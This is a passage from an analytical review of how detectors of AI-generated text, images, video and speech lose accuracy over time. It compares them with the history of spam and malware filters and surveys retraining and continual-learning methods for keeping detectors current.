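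The detector's raw scores had slightly larger calibration errors on newer generators, with a correlation of 0.30 between release date and error. After controlling for how well the detector recognised each generator, the correlation fell to 0.01.

Detectors may still age despite that result. Newer generators were somewhat harder to recognise (a correlation of −0.30 between date and AUC), and if age harms detectors in this way, controlling for competence removes that harm from the comparison. For the adjusted scores, the link with date was 0.36 both before and after Biswas controlled for competence. Neither figure is statistically significant, but with only 21 generators the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

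The type of fake affected the detector's performance much more than its date did. The AUCs that Biswas lists average 0.91 for six face-swap programs, three of them from 2023, but only 0.63 for nine generators that create whole faces and 0.64 for six that animate a face. The detector did worse on Wav2Lip, a 2019 program that matches lips to speech (0.47), than on BlendFace, a face-swap program from 2023 (0.94). As with text, the distance between a generator's output and the detector's training data predicts failure better than the generator's date does.

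### Video

The same change in the type of fake has made many video detectors obsolete. They were trained to find altered faces in real footage, but current generators create the whole scene. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of people speaking in public and made 2,420 artificial versions with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces.

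On CelebDF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps and animated faces, the two best detectors had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.92. On the new clips, their AUCs fell to 0.50 and 0.63. GenD-PE had the highest AUC of the nine detectors on these clips, at 0.70. CelebDF++ is also recent, so the age of the fakes can't explain the difference.

The researchers then retrained GenD-PE on clips from one new generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. They trained it only on official statements, a category with 71 real clips, and tested it on casual videos and studio interviews. The table also lists how often people recognised each generator's clips.

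| Generator | AUC before retraining | AUC after retraining | AI clips that people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 77% |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 48% |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 75% |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 59% |
| LTX 2.3, animating a photograph | 0.87 | 0.67 | 25% |

Retraining on a few dozen clips from one generator thus restored most of the detector's lost performance on three commercial generators from other companies. It didn't help on Kling and made the detector worse on LTX. The choice of generator was partly luck, because retraining on Wan 2.2 left the average AUC unchanged and retraining on LTX lowered it. New video generators evidently share some traces, but nobody could have known in advance which generator's clips to collect.

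People and detectors failed on different clips. Participants called 25% of the LTX clips fake, about the same share as for real clips (24%), but the LTX clips were among the easier ones for GenD-PE. People caught 77% of the Grok Imagine clips, while eight of the nine detectors did worse than guessing on them, with an AUC below 0.5. Across all seven generators, people caught 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% of the fakes in CelebDF++. Shykula and colleagues estimate that about 118 people took part, mostly students at technical universities.

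A later detector, CaDet, does better on the same clips. *VAE Rhythm* (2026) reports that it averages an AUC of 0.83 across DF26's four commercial generators and three models from 2026. CaDet uses traces that generators leave when they decode their compressed internal data into frames. Current video is therefore at least partly detectable, despite the near-chance results from older detectors, but 0.83 is far too low for a strict threshold.

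Rankings of video detectors also vary with the generators used to test them. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review, cites a test of 33 detectors on 31 generators. I3D had an AUC of 0.89 on videos animated from a still picture but only 0.61 on those from commercial generators, while TimeSformer had 0.76 on the first group and 0.87 on the second. An average score for video detectors in a given year would depend heavily on which detectors and generators the researchers picked.

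### Deepfakes in circulation

Laboratory collections may not resemble the fakes that people come across. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as possible fakes in 2024, on X or on TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists. The material came from 88 websites and covered 52 languages.

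Open-source detectors' AUCs were on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the benchmarks their developers had used. A 50% fall from a nearly perfect AUC reduces a detector to about chance level. The highest AUC for any open-source detector was 0.58.

Newer generators only partly explain the detectors' worse results on this test. Users mostly submitted items they couldn't judge themselves, so both the real and the fake examples were unusually difficult. The files had also passed through social media, and many contained languages missing from the detectors' training data. The test can't separate these causes. It also doesn't measure how quickly detectors become less accurate, because there is no earlier collection of the same kind for comparison.

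Commercial detectors did better, and so did open-source detectors that Chandra and colleagues retrained on 60% of the collection and tested on the rest. Neither group matched trained human analysts, whose labels disagreed less than 10% of the time. The commercial results for audio may be inflated, because fakes that the commercial detectors missed were less likely to be labelled fake. When no source could settle whether a recording was fake, the analysts labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors flagged it.

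### Artificial speech

Fewer tests compare older and newer speech generators. *AUDETER* (2025) found that pretrained detectors were notably less accurate on more recent text-to-speech systems. But accuracy also changed with the collection of real speech used for comparison, even when the artificial speech came from the same system. Some of the apparent decline in audio detection may therefore again come from the choice of real recordings rather than from newer generators.

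*Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) ordered text-to-speech systems by publication date and measured each one's drift, which is how far its output lies from familiar data in a detector's internal representation. Three detectors with very different error rates all showed more drift for the latest systems, such as StyleTTS2, than for early ones. One of the three still made no errors on any system, so more drift can be a reason to check a detector but doesn't show that it has failed.

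## What spam and malware filtering shows about ageing detectors

Nobody has tracked detectors of AI content for more than a few years. Spam and malware filters are much older, and researchers have tested them on emails and apps collected over more than a decade. Those tests show how quickly an unchanged filter gets worse and what keeps one working. The comparison has limits, because spammers and malware writers try to get past filters, whereas many people who use AI don't try to hide it.

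### Filters that count words

Early spam filters relied on hand-written rules, such as rejecting any message with a subject line in capitals. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes spending about six months on such rules. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of Graham's spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the legitimate mail. But the last few per cent of spam were hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages.

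Graham then had a program learn the words from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. If a word occurs b times in B spam messages and g times in G legitimate ones, its spam probability is

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Doubling g makes false alarms rarer. A word that occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail gets a probability of 0.91. For each new message, the filter takes the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

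P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

The filter treats the message as spam if P is above 0.9. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) traces the idea to two papers from 1998.

The formula also shows how to beat the filter. A message whose only notable word has a probability of 0.91 counts as spam. If the sender adds one word with a probability of 0.2, P falls to 0.72 and the message gets through.

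Spammers didn't adapt to filters at once. Microsoft trained its first spam filter on the mail of 20 users and left it unchanged for many months, and words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long time. Once filters were widespread, spammers learned which words to avoid. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) lists some of their tricks: writing "v.ia.g.ra", putting invisible HTML comments in the middle of words, and padding messages with ordinary English. Some filters were then changed to remove the stray punctuation and count it as further evidence of spam.

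Some changes in spam had nothing to do with filters. Fawcett counted how often certain words appeared in each week's spam during 2002. "Free" and "click" came and went all year, while "Nigeria" and "beneficiary" suddenly became common in week 18, when a wave of scam letters arrived. Before such letters spread, "Nigeria" had been weak evidence of spam. A new scam could therefore abruptly change which words helped identify spam, even while advertisements for mortgages and pornography continued. A new generator can change the signs of AI-generated content in much the same way.

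### A game between the filter and the sender

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this contest as a mathematical game. The filter adds up a score for each word in a message, much like Nakajima and Mizuno's word-based detector, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Each change the sender makes to the message has a cost. The sender looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

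Suppose that a message scores 3 points above the spam threshold, and that each innocent word added lowers the score by 0.5 and the sender's gain by 1 unit. Six words are enough to get the message through. In the experiments, a delivered spam message was worth 20 units to the sender, so adding the words would still leave a gain of 14.

The filter can anticipate this. Let A(x) be the message that the sender would send in place of an original spam message x. When a message x′ arrives, the filter works out which originals the sender would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

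P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x for which A(x) = x′

It then compares this with the probability that a legitimate sender would write x′. A message full of innocent words that would help it get past a filter no longer looks innocent, because a spammer would send exactly that kind of message.

Dalvi and colleagues tried both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table gives the results when a false alarm counted ten times as much as a missed spam message.

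| What the sender does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words completely defeated the ordinary filter but did not help the spammer against the other filter. However, the experiment assumes that each side knows the other's costs and methods. People who build real filters have to guess what spammers will do, so their filters would probably do worse than this.

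Dalvi and colleagues had a spam sender and a filter adapt to each other over repeated rounds, and the two never settled into a stable state. The sender filled spam with the words that looked most innocent, and after retraining, the filter no longer treated those words as innocent. The sender then dropped them, so they looked innocent again by the next round. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, with no long-term decline.

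The researchers also tested the effect of changing the data without an opponent, by training filters on the mailing list and testing them on a different collection of email. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection. So in these experiments the opponent caused nearly all of the drop in performance, whereas AI-content detectors can fail without one.

### How long each trick lasted

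SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, runs hundreds of tests on each message. Each test usually checks for one trick, so researchers can follow individual tricks for years. Pu and Webb did this in 2006, and *Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008) repeated the work on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007.

| What happened to the trick | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| It died out | 48% of tests | 51% |
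| It persisted | 13% | 31% |
| It fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern | 39% | 18% |

Both studies found that about half of the tricks died out, but differences in method weaken this agreement. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, which counted even tricks that never appeared in their mail as extinct. They also used a later version of SpamAssassin, in which many of the tests were different.

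Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, compared how common each spamming trick was before and after SpamAssassin could detect it. They ran six releases of the filter, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010.

| Trick or sign | Share of spam before SpamAssassin had a rule for it | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
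| Invalid Outlook message number | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Sender's address ending in digits | 19% | 6% |
| Message in HTML only | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |

Most spam tricks became rarer after a filter rule against them appeared, but the rule wasn't always the cause. Disguising words with HTML began to decline at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin released its rules for it in June 2004. Other filters may have caught it earlier. The decline of "delve" was similarly hard to explain.

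Spammers' tricks seem to have lasted longer when there were more ways to do them. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, replaced ordinary letters with their numeric HTML codes. Legitimate mail almost never does this, so the trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 it had vanished. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with HTML comments and other tags rose from 7% to 15%, because spammers could do this in many ways and some were hard to detect.

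Spam as a whole changed less than these examples suggest. Guerra and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis in which Sullivan reduced SpamAssassin's results for 2,500 messages to two underlying dimensions. The dimension that stayed constant over time accounted for 70% of the information, and the one that changed accounted for 16%. Guerra and colleagues found that 41% of their own messages belonged to a group that every release caught fairly well, with even the 2002 release catching 57% of it. These were probably undisguised advertisements for pills and similar products.

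### How fast unchanged filters got worse

A spam filter that nobody is attacking can lose accuracy slowly. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) trained a filter on one month of a person's mail, tested it on a later month and measured error as 1 − AUC. In one mailbox, error was 0.02% with the most recent training mail, 0.2% with mail about five months older and 0.1% with mail about six months older. The 0.2% error is ten times the original, but still means an AUC of 0.998. In another mailbox, error rose from 0.015% to about 0.025% over about ten months, which could have been chance.

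At Hotmail, by contrast, some of the engineers' techniques worked well on a wide range of stored mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment. Spammers could open Hotmail accounts and send themselves test messages until some got through. They had little reason to do this for one person's filter. How quickly a filter aged therefore seems to have depended more on how much someone stood to gain by beating it than on the passage of time.

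Guerra and colleagues compared six SpamAssassin releases by how many rules each one matched on a spam message. The January 2007 release matched the most rules on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that the release caught less spam, because the 2009 release had rules for newer tricks and could overtake it even if the older release caught just as much as before. The 2007 release caught at least 98% of the messages in the two largest groups that the researchers identified, which together made up 77% of all the spam.

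Filters also became worse at catching old spam. SpamAssassin's maintainers removed rules that no longer seemed useful, and by 2009 their newest release caught practically none of one group of mostly old spam, while the 2002 release had caught 17% of it. This kind of spam had become rare, but it was slightly more common again in the last years of the collection. Detectors trained only on text from new language models have the same weakness. Guerra and colleagues suggest combining old and new filters, though in Nakajima and Mizuno's test a simple combination of 23 detectors flagged far more human abstracts.

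### What brought spam under control

Spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007, yet by then only a small fraction of it reached inboxes. Better learning methods helped, and so did three sources of information that a filter can't get from the wording of a single message.

The first was a constant supply of fresh labels. Graham had proposed giving every user a second delete button, for spam, so that each deletion would help train the filter. Hotmail later asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to say whether a message they had received was spam. Its engineers could train a new filter on more than a million messages in about an hour, so they never had to keep an old one for long.

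Filters also began to check where messages came from. Nick Feamster, a computer scientist quoted by Georgia Tech, argued that content filters were losing because spammers could change their wording more easily than engineers could build filters. A sending computer's address is harder to change. Email providers shared lists of addresses known for spam and refused mail from them. Spammers responded by renting networks of hijacked computers, at one point for about $3 per computer a month. This got round the lists but made spam more expensive to send and left spammers dependent on the companies that hosted their control systems. In the second mailbox that Martins da Cruz and Cormack studied, the daily volume of spam dropped abruptly in November 2008, when one such company, McColo, went offline.

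Authentication made it harder for spammers to impersonate a trusted domain. A domain's owner publishes a record or cryptographic key, which the receiving server uses to check that a message came from that domain. The check doesn't show that the message is honest. When one of these systems, SenderID, was new, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, because anyone can register a domain and authenticate mail from it. But authentication let filters attach a reputation to a domain, so they could trust mail from a known bank without also trusting mail from its impersonators.

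*Is Email Business Dying?*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, examines fifteen years of spam and describes it as a persistent problem, despite reports that its volume was falling. Keeping spam out of inboxes takes continual work.

### Malware signatures and repacked files

Antivirus programs traditionally recognise malicious software by its signature, a pattern that analysts take from a known malicious file. The signature may be a distinctive sequence of bytes or a hash, which is a short code calculated from the whole file. Signatures rarely match harmless programs, but they match only malware that analysts have already seen.

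Repacking defeats a simple signature. The attacker compresses or encrypts the program and adds a small routine that unpacks the program when the file is run. The new file has different bytes and a different hash, but it does the same thing on the victim's device. Encrypting the program with another key takes almost no effort and produces another unfamiliar file.

Developers therefore built detectors that learn broader features, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. These are harder to change than a hash because the malware needs some of them to work, but malware writers can still disguise them. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoumniBot, an Android program that garbles the file declaring its permissions.

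### How tests flattered malware detectors

By 2018, researchers were reporting F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detectors. F1 reflects both missed malware and false flags. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that such scores depended heavily on two choices in the design of the tests.

One was that researchers commonly shuffled apps from all years, trained a detector on most of them and tested it on the rest. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so the detector had usually trained on programs from the same families as the malware in the test, including some released later. In real use, it would also have to detect malware from families that didn't exist when its developers trained it. Pendlebury and colleagues measured the difference using two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, and 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of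 them malware.

| How the data were arranged | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All years shuffled together | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Tested on apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The share of malware in the test could hide this ageing completely. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even when tested on newer apps than it was trained on. A program that called every app malicious would have scored 0.95.

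To describe ageing in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate F1 separately for each month after training and take the area under the resulting curve. If f₁, f₂, …, f_N are the scores for N successive periods, the area under time is

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)/2, for k from 1 to N − 1

A perfect detector that never ages scores 1. For F1 values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.8 and 0.6, and the area under time is the average of those two, 0.7.

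Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 also give 0.7. The measure is useful for choosing between detectors, but only the separate monthly scores show whether a detector declined steadily or collapsed.

Over the 24 months, DREBIN's area under time was 0.58, MaMaDroid's was 0.32 and a neural network's was 0.64. DREBIN beat the neural network in the first few months and then fell behind. A detector that performs better at release may therefore be the wrong choice for someone who can't retrain it. All three detectors declined, although the drop in the last three months is partly due to the small number of apps from that period.

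Retraining doesn't remove the problem altogether. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained detectors may perform inconsistently over time.

### Twelve years of Android apps

Haque and colleagues followed frozen detectors for much longer. They collected just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015, and trained four kinds of detector on apps from the first two years. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees.

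| Apps in the test | F1 | AUC | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14, held out from training | 0.97 | 0.996 | 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 64% | 1.3% |

Most of the loss came within about three years, and the detector got only somewhat worse over the next eight. It also flagged fewer harmless apps as it aged, so an operator who heard only complaints about false alarms might have thought it was improving.

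These averages don't show the large differences between years. The share of malware missed in 2016 and 2017 has a standard deviation of 31 percentage points across years and repeated runs. Unless the runs varied greatly, the detector must have done far better in one year than the other. That would fit a sudden drop in performance better than a gradual decline.

Results were similar on API Graph, an older collection of apps. A LightGBM detector trained on apps from 2012 missed 22% of malware in 2013, 48% in 2014 and an average of 45% from 2015 to 2018. Its miss rate more than doubled in one year, then changed little on average. The two collections contain different apps and features, so the figures don't establish a general rate of ageing for malware detectors.

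The true miss rates may be higher. Haque and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they left out apps flagged by one to three. Malware that no antivirus program had recognised would therefore count as harmless, and a detector that missed it would be marked correct.

New families of malware seem to drive much of this ageing, just as new generators do for AI content. Haque and colleagues found a growing number of families that appeared for the first time or only once. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark that also covers twelve years of Android malware, likewise concludes that detectors become less reliable as malware evolves, and that methods designed to adapt to these changes also have trouble with them.

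### How far the comparison holds

Spam and malware have to keep some of the features that give them away. Graham's main argument was that spammers can disguise everything except their message, because they still have to make their offer. If filters forced them to write only a bland sentence and a link, fewer people would respond and spam would stop being profitable. Dalvi and colleagues model this limit in their game as a cost for each change. Malware likewise has to steal the password or lock the files to be worth spreading.

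AI content has no such minimum. A generated portrait doesn't need waxy skin to be useful, and an essay doesn't need a chatbot's favourite words. Removing these cues usually improves the result. In terms of the earlier bound, the total variation distance between human and AI content could shrink towards zero without making the AI content less useful, whereas a spammer whose messages became identical to ordinary mail would no longer be selling anything. When someone uses AI for a scam, a platform can still look for the scam itself, such as a request to send money to an unfamiliar account, without knowing who or what wrote it.

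The comparison is too pessimistic in another respect. Spammers changed whatever the filters caught, but many people use chatbots openly, or at least don't edit the output to hide its origin. Their text can remain easy to detect for as long as the model keeps producing the same patterns. This may help explain why Nakajima and Mizuno's frozen detector for Qwen models aged so slowly.

The lack of an opponent also changes when failures occur. Thousands of spammers adopted new tricks at different times, so the mix of spam changed gradually even when individual tricks vanished quickly. But a few companies make the most popular generators, and a single release can change the output of everyone who uses one. AI-content detectors should therefore fail more suddenly on any one generator than spam filters do on spam, though the images from X show that average performance across many generators can still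 fall smoothly.

Fresh labels are harder to get from the public for AI text than for spam. Most people recognise spam, so their reports are good training data. Readers who don't use chatbots much can barely tell AI text from human text, so a button for reporting AI content would mostly collect their guesses. However, developers of AI detectors can produce as many labelled examples as they like once a generator is publicly available, whereas developers of spam filters couldn't request samples from spammers. A few hundred of GPT-5's abstracts were enough to repair Nakajima and Mizuno's detector.

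Judging content by its sender works only in some settings. A social network can examine an account's age and past posts, as an email provider examines a domain. A teacher with one essay has no comparable record, and a student's reputation would be a poor reason for an accusation. A false accusation of cheating is also harder to undo than a filtering mistake, since a legitimate email can be retrieved from the spam folder. Provenance marks, which record where content came from, are a closer counterpart to sender authentication.

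The testing methods used for spam and malware filters apply almost unchanged to AI detectors. Developers should train a detector only on material that predates the test period, as AI-GenBench does for images. They should also take the human and AI examples from the same period. When Martins da Cruz and Cormack combined old legitimate mail with new spam, their filter learned to recognise new messages and flagged far more legitimate mail as spam. It had picked up on dates, server names and even the wrong time zone for the season. Most of the error disappeared when they removed these clues.

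AI detectors could easily have the same problem. Writing from before 2022 is the safest source of human text, and text from current chatbots is newer. A detector trained on both might learn which topics and expressions are recent, then flag people for writing about current events. Nakajima and Mizuno avoided much of this risk because their models rewrote the old abstracts that they used as human examples.

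## Keeping detectors current, and marking content at its source

Spam filters stayed useful because engineers kept retraining them on new mail. Developers of AI-content detectors can do the same after each new generator, and some try to build detectors that need retraining less often. Most of the measured gains are for images. Retraining works quickly for text, but trying to cover every model at once leads to more false alarms or more missed AI text. Companies can also have their generators mark content when it is created, which avoids relying on cues that go out of date, as long as the mark survives.

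### Training on more generators, or on real images

One way to slow the decline is to train a detector on many generators. *Community Forensics* (2024) paired 2.7 million images from thousands of generators with as many real ones. On the project's own benchmark, the resulting detector was right 89.2% of the time. A detector trained on GenImage, a widely used collection with eight generators, was right 81.8% of the time, according to figures in Miyachi and Uys's *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The detector trained on more generators therefore made about two-fifths fewer errors, but it averaged only 75–78% in the comparison by Ren and colleagues.

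Liu and colleagues start from real photographs instead, arguing that the physics of cameras changes less than generators do. Their method compresses a photograph into a set of numbers, adds a little random noise to some of them, and turns the numbers back into a picture that looks like the original but differs slightly. A detector that can separate photographs from these near-copies should also reject most generated images, even though it was never trained on any. They also train the detector on compressed and edited versions of each picture, so that it relies less on traces that sharing destroys.

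On images from recent generators, this detector was 91.3% accurate, falling to 84.2% after the pictures had gone through apps, filters and screenshots. The best published rival scored 88.8% and 65.8% on the same two tests. Part of that lead comes from building on DINOv3, a network that had already learned to represent pictures from a huge unlabelled collection. When Liu and colleagues trained DINOv3 on GenImage's fakes, it scored 86.2% and 73.4%, so their method added about 5 and 11 points. The detector wrongly flagged 5.3% of unaltered real pictures and 14.7% of real pictures that had gone through apps, filters and screenshots, far above the 1% that a strict user would accept.

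### FOX and the newest image generators

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) presents FOX, a detector that also builds on DINOv3. Of the 360,000 fakes in its training set, 98.4% came from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The developers adjusted only a small part of the network and stopped when it did best on an independent collection of images.

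The choice of when to stop training mattered a lot. On images like those in the training set, the AUC was about 0.999 regardless of the stopping point. But on five unfamiliar generators, the AUC was 0.950 when that score was used to choose the stopping point and 0.997 when the independent collection was used instead. Longer training had evidently taught the detector the quirks of familiar fakes, which couldn't be detected by testing it on similar fakes.

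They then tested FOX on 33 generators it hadn't been trained on, 14 of them released after December 2024. Four other detectors were trained on the same images with the same stopping rule. The figures for the 19 older generators are derived from the published averages.

| Detector | Mean AUC, all 33 generators | 19 older generators | 14 newest generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOX | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.934 |
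| B-Free | 0.916 | 0.937 | 0.888 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.915 | 0.958 | 0.856 |
| RINE | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.837 |
| SPAI | 0.822 | 0.820 | 0.825 |

FOX is clearly the most accurate on both groups, but the table gives no sign that its accuracy declines more slowly than the others'. Its AUC is 0.047 lower on the newest generators than on the older ones, while RINE's is 0.033 lower and SPAI's is about the same on both. A smaller drop doesn't count for much in a weaker detector, though, because its AUC has less room to fall.

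Most of FOX's drop comes from one generator, FLUX.2 Klein, on which its AUC was 0.536, close to guessing. Its AUC on the other 13 new generators averaged 0.965. The four retrained rivals also did little better than guessing on FLUX.2 Klein, or worse. But DeFake, a detector the researchers hadn't retrained, scored 0.865 on it, so the images did contain usable traces. This looks like the pattern in text detection, with small losses on most releases and a very large loss on one.

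Retraining on fresh data helped some detectors much more than others. RINE, which had become nearly useless on images from X by late 2025, averaged 0.581 across the 33 generators in its released version and 0.856 after retraining. B-Free did not improve, averaging 0.922 before retraining and 0.916 after.

AUC understates FOX's drop on new generators. If the scores for real and AI images follow equally wide normal curves, as in the earlier examples, a detector with an AUC of 0.981 catches about 73% of AI images at a 1% false positive rate, and one with an AUC of 0.934 catches about 42%.

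A poorly set threshold can also make a detector less accurate. FOX had an AUC of 0.900 on images from Adobe's Firefly, but at its standard threshold it was right only 58.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On images from GPT-Image-1.5, its AUC was 0.949 and its accuracy was 72.9%. A better threshold would help, as it would have with GLIDE's images, but the operator would have to know to change it.

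Performance on a benchmark may not carry over to social media, either. The released version of B-Free, which averaged 0.922 here, caught only 41.7% of the AI images from X in late 2025.

FOX shows that a detector can work on most generators it wasn't trained on. It is weaker evidence that a detector will keep working over time, because its training fakes came from models released in 2025, and a few of the 14 newest generators are no newer than that. Only testing the same frozen version over the next few years could show how well it holds up.

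### Updating a detector without making it forget

Updating a detector can make it less reliable. *LiteUpdate* (2025) reports that fine-tuning detectors on a new generator's images improved their performance on that generator but substantially reduced it on others. Continual learning methods are designed to add new knowledge to a detector while preserving what it has already learned.

*DECODE* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss as average forgetting, which is the drop from the detector's best past accuracy on each earlier generator to its present accuracy, averaged across those generators. If accuracy has fallen from 99% to 97% on one generator and from 98% to 94% on another, average forgetting is 3 percentage points.

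Researchers trained a detector on eight generators, one after another. With ordinary updates, its average accuracy on the generators learned so far fell to 69.5% after the fourth, the face-swap program BlendFace. Part of the drop came from new training overwriting features the detector needed for older fakes. The rest came from the final step, which turns those features into a verdict. After later updates, the detector still had a high AUC on images from Imagen 3, meaning its scores separated real from fake well, but it labelled many of those images wrongly. Realigning the final step recovered most of the lost accuracy.

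DECODE addresses the two problems separately. During each update, a penalty discourages changes that overlap with earlier ones. Afterwards, the program recalculates its final step from an archive of 50 real and 50 generated images for each generator it has learned. After learning all eight generators, it averaged 99.4% accuracy, with 0.39 points of forgetting. On eleven generators it had never trained on, it averaged 95.4%, compared with 89.1% for the next best method.

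The ordinary method had recovered to 96.9% by the eighth generator, so DECODE's main benefit was avoiding the earlier periods of poor performance, which matter to anyone using the detector at the time. Cai and colleagues deliberately mixed very different kinds of generator in non-chronological order, so the experiment tests abrupt changes well but is a poor guide to how often real releases would cause them.

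### Adapting from a few examples

Images from commercial generators can be expensive to collect in bulk, so several methods try to work with only a few. *Few-Shot Learner Generalizes Across AI-Generated Image Detection* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to place images from the same generator close together in an abstract space. To add a generator, the method averages the positions of ten of its images, without retraining the network. The detector then checks whether each new picture is closer to that average or to the average for real images, and labels it accordingly.

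Ten example images raised the detector's mean accuracy on unfamiliar generators from 77.1% to 84.1%. The gain was 20 points for BigGAN, the only GAN in the test, and less than one point for Stable Diffusion. Examples seem to help most when the new generator is least like the old ones, which is when a detector most needs them. However, all of these generators are old, and 84% is still too low for most uses.

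More recent methods do better. *EvoKnow* (2026) also uses ten images from each new generator, and averages 98.7% on GenImage when it groups generators into families, compared with 96.9% when it keeps a separate module for each generator. In a preliminary test in *Fleet* (2026), accuracy on the original images fell only from 99.98% to 99.78% after five small updates in a row. Accuracy on GPT-4o's images rose from 88.1% to 91.0% as the detector learned later generators.

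The best method depends on how many labelled images are available. *Images as Tables* (Walter, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) gives a general-purpose prediction model a small table of labelled images to consult, so the detector doesn't need retraining. This approach beat a recent specialised detector by up to 8.2% when labels were scarce, but lost by 7.4% when they were plentiful. Careful selection also reduces the number of images needed. *LiteUpdate* got about the same accuracy from 1,000 well-chosen images as from 5,000 random ones.

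*DEDCA* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that adapts without labels. It classifies each image once by its content and once by its low-level traces, and adjusts itself where the two results differ. It averaged 92.0% on GenImage. This could shorten the wait for an updated detector after a new generator is released, since nobody has to identify the generator's images first. But if both methods misclassified those images, the results would match and the detector would not correct the error.

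### What a slow repair costs

If a detector collapses n times in T months and each repair takes d months, it largely fails to detect the newest generator's output for a share n × d / T of the time. Nakajima and Mizuno found roughly two collapses in three years across three companies' text models. At that rate, if each repair took two months, the detector would largely fail on the newest generator for 4 months out of 36, or 11% of the time.

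| Delay before each repair | Months largely blind | Share of three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1 | 3% |
| 1 month | 2 | 6% |
| 2 months | 4 | 11% |
| 6 months | 12 | 33% |
| 12 months | 24 | 67% |

Halving the delay helps as much as halving the number of collapses, and it is probably easier, because a detector's makers control their own schedule but not other companies' releases. The calculation is only illustrative, since it assumes that the blind periods don't overlap, and the detector may still catch content from older generators during them.

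The delay in updating a detector includes the time it takes to notice the failure, collect samples, retrain, set a new threshold and move users to the new version. Noticing may take longest, since a detector gives no warning when it misses new content. Makers can avoid waiting for complaints by testing their detector on output from every major new generator the day it comes out.

BitMind, the company where Miyachi and Uys work, collects samples through an ongoing competition. It pays some participants to produce images and videos that fool current detectors, and others to submit better detectors. Miyachi and Uys tested three versions of the company's own detector on a fixed set of images from recent generators. The November 2025 version, which had not trained on images from those generators, had an AUC of 0.842. The January and April 2026 versions, which had trained on other images from the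 same generators, scored 0.891 and 0.902. For video, three versions scored 0.864, 0.904 and 0.936.

These image versions came out about two and three months apart. If a generator were released at a random time between versions, the next version that could include it would be five to seven weeks away on average, or half the gap. If the detector failed twice in three years and each repair took six weeks, it would be ineffective about 8% of the time.

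Frequent retraining keeps a detector from getting worse, but even a recently updated one can miss many fakes when the cases are hard. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the collection of suspected fakes from social media, the April version had AUCs of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for videos, but it caught only 58% of fake images and 24% of fake videos at a 1% false positive rate.

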